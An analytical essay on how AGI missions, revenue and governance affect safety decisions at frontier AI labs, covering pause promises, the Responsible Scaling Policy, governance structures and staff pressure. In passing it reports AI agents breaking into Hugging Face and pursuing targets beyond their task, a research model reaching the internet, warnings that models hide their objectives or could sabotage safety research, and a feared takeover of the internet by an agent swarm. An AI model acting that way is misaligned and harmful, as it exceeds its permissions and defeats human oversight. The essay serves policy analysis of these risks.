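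In the budget equation, closing the loop makes each dollar of research compute produce a larger improvement. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, and they also speed up the next round of research. A lab that achieved this a few months before its rivals could build a lead that would be hard to overcome, so a researcher who wants AGI and an investor who wants higher sales can support the same project.

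Their interests could still diverge over who uses the best model, since Anthropic's researchers and its paying customers need the same chips. If the loop became productive enough, a lab might do better to keep its newest model for internal use and sell an older one. A long-term investor could accept that, but one who wanted higher revenue next quarter would object.

凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the November amendment, says Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. Keeping people involved could slow the research. If a competitor stopped doing so and moved ahead, Anthropic would have to choose between this limit and the revenue it needs for its commitments.

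The company expects to face these questions soon. In the amendment of 2 November, it warned that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The policy ties the safeguards Anthropic must have to what its models can do. Eight days later, the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The warning is fairly believable, because Anthropic would be liable for misleading investors and uses Claude heavily in its own work. 凤凰网 notes, however, that sceptics may see such statements as promotion, because a prospectus is also meant to attract investors.

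### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising, one of OpenAI's sources of revenue, has a much weaker connection to AGI. Altman once called it a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the annual rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

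The $3 billion figure is extrapolated to a full year from a very busy shopping period, so $2 billion is probably a better estimate. Either amount is small compared with Meta's advertising income or OpenAI's total revenue.

OpenAI says advertising helps it offer a free version of ChatGPT to more than a billion people a week. This fits its mission, and many of those people could not or would not pay for a subscription. But even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue comes to less than $3 per weekly user. To support free use on that income, OpenAI has to make its models very cheap to run. Research into doing so is also useful for AGI, because a lab that needs fewer chips to serve its customers can give more to its scientists.

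The worry is that advertisers also pay for things other than more capable models. Friar wrote that ads are valuable when people are "close to a decision", such as choosing a hotel. A team trying to increase this revenue would work on recommendations, recognising when someone wants to buy, and giving people reasons to return to ChatGPT, none of which requires a model that can do a week's work alone.

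Advertising may conflict with making AI more autonomous. ChatGPT can show a hotel advertisement to someone who asks it for a list of hotels, but someone whose agent books the best one might never look at a list. OpenAI could charge the hotel a commission instead, and Friar describes commerce as another part of the business. But a company that depended on showing ads would have some reason to keep people involved in choices that an agent could make for them.

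There is little evidence so far that advertising has redirected OpenAI's research. Altman postponed the ads during the code red, but this was easy because they were not yet earning anything. Postponing them again would be more informative now that tens of thousands of advertisers use the ad service and OpenAI has publicly reported how fast the service is growing.

### What business customers pay for

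Usage fees, which rise as customers give Claude more work, brought Anthropic $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. A model that can repair a large program overnight will bring in more usage fees than one that can only answer questions about it.

| Source of revenue | What increases it | What research it encourages |
|---|---|---|
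| Advertising | More people making buying decisions in the chat | Cheap, popular models and better recommendations |
| Subscriptions | More people continuing to pay | Models noticeably better than the free version, at a limited cost per user |
| Usage fees | Customers giving models more work | Models that can finish long and difficult tasks alone |

Usage fees for coding give labs a stronger incentive to work towards AGI than advertising does, because businesses will pay for each step towards the autonomous, economically valuable work in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Better coding tools also speed up the lab's own research. This helps explain why OpenAI moved towards coding and business customers in March 2026.

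The incentive is imperfect, because a lab can earn twice as much from a job if its model uses twice as much text to finish it. Competition limits this, since customers who can leave at any time will compare what each job costs them. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the growth in Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Businesses also want many things that have little to do with AGI, such as the secure payroll automation that Cohere's customers ask for. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic would find their requests hard to refuse, even if meeting them took engineers away from the next model.

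Selling to programmers may also narrow a lab's idea of how to reach AGI. Code is easy to test, and customers notice improvements within days. A researcher who wants to replace the basic design of language models might need five years to produce something the lab could sell. Coding revenue can pay for that researcher's chips, but managers who have to pay next year's compute bill will find it easier to approve another improvement to the coding model.

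## Whether the mission makes labs safer

Delaying a model is expensive for a company with a huge compute bill due next year, even if its staff think the model is unsafe. People disagree about whether a mission makes a lab more willing to bear that expense.

Anthropic's leaders think the mission makes labs safer, because a company whose founders and staff joined to make AI go well should be prepared to launch late or lose a contract when a company that only wanted sales would not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that caution can spread to rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

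The opposing view is that a mission to build AGI lets a lab justify racing. Its leaders believe AGI could be catastrophic if the wrong people built it, and they don't think of themselves as the wrong people, so getting there first starts to look like a safety measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this pushes its rivals into both races. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, writing that setting an example works best from the front but that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

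A product-first company can have reasons to be careful without a theory about AGI. Microsoft does not want to lose customers who trust it with their email, and any company that sells a dangerous product may have to pay damages. But a product-first company may neglect harms that its customers don't notice, or that keep them using the product longer, and it has the usual commercial reason to launch before its competitors.

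All these companies say they care about safety, so the useful evidence is what they have given up for it.

### How a careful lab can end up racing

Suppose two labs are equally likely to build AGI first. One believes that if both hurry, its own AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20% chance. Going slowly would halve the danger from either lab, but a lab that slowed down alone would have only a 20% chance of finishing first.

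The table gives this lab's estimate of the overall chance of disaster. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a lab that thinks it is no safer than its rival, and that either would have a 20% chance of disaster if it rushed.

| | Lab thinks it is safer than its rival | Lab thinks it is no safer |
|---|---|---|
| Both hurry | 15% | 20% |
| Only this lab slows down | 17% | 18% |
| Only the rival slows down | 10% | 18% |
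| Both slow down | 7.5% | 10% |

A lab that thinks it is safer than its rival concludes that slowing down alone would make the world more dangerous, because the rival would probably reach AGI first. A lab with a more modest view of its own safety would slow down even if no other lab did. A lab can therefore hurry because it is confident that it is careful. Its rival may be just as confident, although at most one of them can be the safer lab.

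Both labs would prefer to slow down together, and if they did, neither would make the world safer by cheating. If each lab could check that the other was complying, their agreement should hold unless one broke it for the money or glory of being first.

The confident lab might still accept a short delay even if its rivals did not. A delay that halved the danger from its own AGI would be worthwhile as long as the lab kept more than a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

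### OpenAI's promises and pauses

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI, and to help it instead. It suggested that the promise might apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping the promise would have been a very large sacrifice, since OpenAI would have had to stop trying to build AGI first. But OpenAI would also have judged whether a rival qualified, and it never announced that one had.

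OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles in April 2026. Four months later, Demis Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that he believed AGI was close, so OpenAI dropped the promise at about the time someone might have asked the company to keep it.

OpenAI had already fallen short on a smaller promise. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people, and pledged the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised compute.

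The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, so a fifth of its 2023 compute would have been only about 2% of its 2025 compute.

OpenAI behaved more cautiously after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order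 to halt.

Stopping for eleven days matters to a lab competing with Anthropic and Google, although OpenAI could presumably have used some of the idle chips to serve ChatGPT. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop, because its agents had just attacked another business and a repeat could have lost it customers or led to a lawsuit. A product-first company might well have done the same.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

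Anthropic made a more formal promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined increasingly strict levels of safeguards and linked them to what the company's models could do. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaces its safety procedures.

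The policy did affect Anthropic's work. To meet its third level, ASL-3, engineers built classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes their cost as reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy.

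In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual skill or one working for a foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round Claude's safeguards, and that few employees could make this danger much worse by stealing the model. That is plausible, but a standard is harder to trust if the company changes it in the month it takes effect.

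In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's main explanation was that the risk to society depends on what all AI developers do, so one company's promises could not keep it low. It also said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that stronger models come out before they finish.

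Anthropic also argued that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

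Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

The rewrite counts against the idea that a safety mission makes a company accept sacrifices for caution, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. Anthropic feared having to stop while careless rivals carried on, but it admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". It argued that if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is also the reasoning of the confident lab in the table.

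The new policy still obliges Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with AI making two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, Anthropic must wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

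Neither duty applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

This gap began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Its best model was then only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's and Google's, so it could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody would catch up soon. Reaching the threshold does require Anthropic to take other steps, including having an outside expert review its risk report.

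### Pacing the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development. Fortune reported that it wanted a pause only if several well-funded labs in more than one country agreed to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily, but argued that this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace (statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

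Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written about algorithms and society, doubted Anthropic's sincerity. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Dario Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead".

By September, Amodei was arguing that companies must slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried about the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

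Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models can deceive people and act independently well enough for researchers to study those dangers in them. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that period lacked these abilities and nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time.

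He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Limits on the pace of development would have to wait for agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then with authoritarian governments. Outside access was therefore the only step Anthropic promised to take alone, although agreements to slow down would need this kind of checking.

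Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would benefit the leader. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably even though their companies were behind. They may have shared Amodei's fears, but agreeing in principle also didn't require them to give anything up.

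Anthropic has unilaterally slowed its development to some extent, although Mowshowitz concluded when it published its prospectus in October that it would not. A month later, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

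Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that the mission affects a lab's decisions, because Anthropic was not responding to an embarrassing failure. But the account is Amodei's own, and outsiders can't tell whether the new model would have been ready to train on time anyway.

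Anthropic also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This should hold Anthropic back much less than the six-week delay. If it finished such a model every ten weeks, its researchers would have to use the previous one for two of those weeks.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The simple model predicts both the six-week delay and the refusal to pause for a lab that trusts itself more than its rivals. Amodei has also asked for laws that would bind Anthropic, including compulsory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He opposes exempting companies from liability merely because they comply with such laws.

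### Lost contracts and late launches

Anthropic has lost government business over its principles. It refused terms that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. A company that cared only about sales would probably have accepted the military's terms.

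The military still used Claude despite the refusal. Journalists later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. A principle that a lab makes sacrifices to uphold may therefore rule out less than people expect.

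Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Restricting Mythos probably lost Anthropic some sales, but any software company would have had reason to fear what criminals might do with it.

Product-first companies have also lost ground through caution. Google held back its chatbot for fear of bad press, which helped lose it the lead. Anthropic made much the same decision about the first Claude out of concern for safety. Both companies released their chatbots soon after ChatGPT succeeded.

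Companies that don't depend on advertising can also neglect their users. The Index describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. The claims allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A lab with a popular chatbot can cause this kind of harm whatever the lab's mission, and OpenAI's wish to bring AI to everyone gives it a reason to make its chatbot popular.

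### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of the Index in July 2026. Its staff used public documents and a survey to gather evidence on nine companies, organised under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged their grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as 0.

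| Company | Place on the scale | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission-driven, with a large business | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Mission-driven, with products inside the mission | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Middle | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | Product-first | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Unclear | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Product-first | 0.87 | D− | No |
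| xAI | Middle | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Mission-driven | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Product-first | 0.33 | F | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grades. DeepSeek, which has a narrower AGI goal and a mission statement that does not mention safety, came second to last. The grades therefore fit the idea that a safety mission makes a lab more careful much better than they fit the idea that any AGI mission does. Meta, a product-first company, scored nearly three times as much as DeepSeek. Meta had also risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Companies seldom change their purpose that quickly, so something other than mission must also affect the grades.

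One such influence is how much a company discloses. Every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that did not, though Z.ai scored only a hundredth of a point above Alibaba. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a statement the Institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Safe Superintelligence could hardly endorse that statement and continue its current work.

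Anthropic got its best grade, a B+, for sharing information. For existential safety, the area closest to its mission, it got a D+, the same as OpenAI. DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. Reviewers called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". They questioned the industry's reliance on looking inside models and reading their reasoning, because detecting a problem this way doesn't prevent it.

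The Institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and that it may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. The second limitation is serious here because a mission would probably influence safety largely through a company's culture. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses, the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's six-week delay.

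The Index's findings on broken promises depend less on the scoring. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some cited what competitors might do. These companies have quite different purposes, so competition explains the retreat better than having or lacking a mission does.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

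A promise is more credible if someone other than the people who made it can enforce it. Anthropic calls its structure "novel" and has given different rights to five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
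| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' returns. This allows them to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it.

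The Trust is supposed to make sure the right people weigh those interests. On a board of seven, for example, it would choose at least four directors. With their 50.1%, the founders could fill the other seats and decide any other general shareholder vote if they agreed with each other, even if every outside investor voted against them. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes the offer to the public as a chance to buy shares without gaining a say in the company.

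According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the Trust tried to impose a very expensive delay, many of the people able to overrule it would have a fortune at risk, though they might also have joined Anthropic because they wanted such delays. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over afterwards. He thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

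The Trust does not normally decide whether Anthropic releases a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need approval from both the board and the Trust only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger already coming from others. The exception is well chosen, because that argument is the easiest for a racing lab to abuse. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

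In most cases, Amodei can hold back a model, and anyone who wants to hold it back against his wishes has to persuade the board. The trustees' main power takes longer to have an effect, since they can replace the directors, who can replace him.

Ordinary shareholders have little chance of enforcing the trust agreement if everyone else ignores it. Sharma reports that an investor or group would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and then throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price of $83, a tenth of all Anthropic's shares would have cost between about $110 billion and $150 billion, depending on which shares are counted. The required stake would cost less because some shares carry no votes, but only a very large group of investors could reach it. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement separately.

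### Who can say no at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust, since it appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, the foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so a director might have to block a launch they had already approved for the company.

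Inside the company, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, which the Future of Life Institute wants them to stop doing.

The foundation's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they removed a popular chief executive.

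DeepMind has no comparable body. Alphabet owns all of it, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which group inside DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Hassabis had influence as chief executive, but Google's refusal to restore DeepMind's independence shows that Google had final authority.

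Mark Zuckerberg likewise holds a majority of Meta's votes. He has said that independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but he can decide who those directors are. They could therefore restrain his executives, but could restrain Zuckerberg only for as long as he allowed it. Anthropic's founders have a similar majority of ordinary votes, but that majority alone doesn't let them choose most of the board.

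Founder control can protect a cautious leader as well as a reckless one. Shareholders could not vote Zuckerberg out for delaying a model by a year, and Anthropic's founders are nearly as safe from investors. These arrangements remove one obstacle to a costly delay, but founders still need a reason to want the delay, and a mission could provide one.

Governments can also intervene when a lab's own governance has not prevented a launch. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The department later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model.

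### What the prospectus says caution may cost

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people inside the company share this concern. According to Nolan, risks take up about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. If a model caused a catastrophe, the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

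Safety precautions could cost investors money. Anthropic says its safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may postpone purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. They are still useful to a cautious manager, because shareholders who complain about a delay will have been told to expect one.

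Sharma's suggested test is for a company's finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic's committed spending for the year from October 2026 averages about $17 billion per 90 days. It could pay that from its cash while still selling its existing models. Falling behind would probably cost it more, because customers spend most of their money on models less than six months old, and a 90-day delay would use up half of that time.

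## What employees recruited for a mission can make a company do

Employees can also force a company to be more cautious, or at least harm it if it ignores them. A lab that hires scarce researchers by promising to make AI go well gives them a standard to judge it by. If they think it is breaking the promise, they can say so publicly or take their skills to a rival. Jan Leike did both in 2024. As Lazzaro (2024) noted in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, his new job at Anthropic sounded almost identical to his old one at OpenAI, so he gave up little of his research by leaving.

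Whether staff can win a demand depends on how much it would cost the company compared with their departure. Suppose a policy makes each of 200 researchers 5% likely to resign, and each resignation costs the company $30 million in delays and recruitment. The company should then expect to lose ten people and $300 million, so it would cancel a $25 million donation to avoid that. But it would accept a delay costing $5 billion only if each researcher were at least about 83% likely to resign.

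Staff have most influence when many of them agree, can make themselves heard and would be hard to replace. OpenAI's employees met all these conditions in November 2023, when 770 of them threatened to quit unless Altman returned, according to Fortune (2025). He did return, but the employees had overruled a board whose job was to protect the mission. Many also held shares that would have lost much of their value if OpenAI had collapsed. Influential employees make a lab safer only if they care enough about safety to risk the company's success.

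The disputes of 2026 were a better test, because in most of them staff wanted more caution.

| Event | What staff wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman's political donation | No more money for a group they thought opposed regulation | Brockman dropped a second $25 million |
| State AI bills | OpenAI's support for regulation | OpenAI backed bills in Illinois and California |
| Petition on pacing AI | Tools for slowing automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
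| Jacob Coxon's resignation | An end to the race towards superintelligence | Dario Amodei largely agreed, but Anthropic kept building |
| David Robinson's resignation | Safety practices like a nuclear plant's | OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls |
| Dismissal of three researchers | Freedom to work with outside safety experts | OpenAI defended the dismissals |

### The donation and the state bills

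Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group backs pro-AI candidates for Congress and expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity, but that some employees saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

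Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on the company's political activity for staff. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

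This is the clearest case of staff getting what they wanted, since Brockman himself mentioned the effect on them. But the second donation was due by the end of March and already late, so he may have had doubts before June. The concession also cost OpenAI little, because the money was Brockman's. It did not seriously weaken Leading the Future, which had taken $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

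Staff influence on OpenAI's position on state laws is harder to judge. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said OpenAI ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing.

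OpenAI also had political reasons to change. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI was enlarging its policy team in September as efforts to regulate AI intensified in both parties. People close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it. Even without dissenting staff, a company might support a mild bill to avoid a stricter one. OpenAI's support for a bill would be stronger evidence of staff influence if its researchers wanted the bill and it would lose the company a lot of business.

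OpenAI's position had also moved away from that of Leading the Future, which the company's president had funded. In September OpenAI's top strategist was calling the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while Leading the Future was paying to have federal law override state AI laws, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026).

Some officials dislike dealing with companies whose staff have this much influence. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies switch between opposing and supporting proposals. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called it an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

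The complaint also matters for safety, because if labs ever agree to slow down together, each will need to trust that the others' executives can keep their word. Employees with the power to block a bad agreement could also block a slowdown, although staff who want one would probably help to enforce it.

### A petition that executives signed

In July, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's research leaders, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

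The endorsements are weak evidence of pressure from below, because some of the people the petition would have pressured had signed it themselves. Endorsing it also required little of the companies, since the signatories did not ask any lab to slow down. They wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone. Huxiu mentions sceptics who thought that leading companies had begun to fall behind and wanted regulation to change the rules.

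The petition may have helped employees more by showing them how many colleagues agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who thinks nobody else is worried has good reason to keep quiet. At OpenAI, 394 people signed, so anyone there who later wanted to object to a launch would know of hundreds of possible allies. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, which would have required more from the labs than an endorsement.

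### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He resigned on 8 September, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving AI. He gave up his equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). This was a real sacrifice because Anthropic went public ten weeks later, though he had been there only four months.

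Coxon made up his mind after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research, according to Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese account drawing on New York Magazine interviews. He recalled that some people in the discussion no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time. He had assumed that society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close.

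Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. In many companies, a manager who said this about the company's main product would soon lose their job. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as the blogger paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob*, but at the same time published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

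Coxon's protest may have been less effective because Amodei already agreed with him about the danger. Staff can sometimes change a company's course by persuading its leaders of a danger they had overlooked. Amodei had signed the July petition, but he thought that Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. Coxon worked on pretraining, and Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but there is no evidence that his resignation caused the delay.

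In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led work on its framework for dangerous capabilities and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier releases. According to Huxiu's account of his essay in The Atlantic, he objected to a culture of releasing models, finding problems and then adding protections. He wanted frontier labs to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where a single human error should not be enough to cause a disaster. But he and his colleagues were hurrying from one release to the next and had little time to consider such a change.

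OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). The company had already announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, so Robinson's departure can't explain all the later changes, and the attack on Hugging Face probably influenced them more.

### Three dismissals

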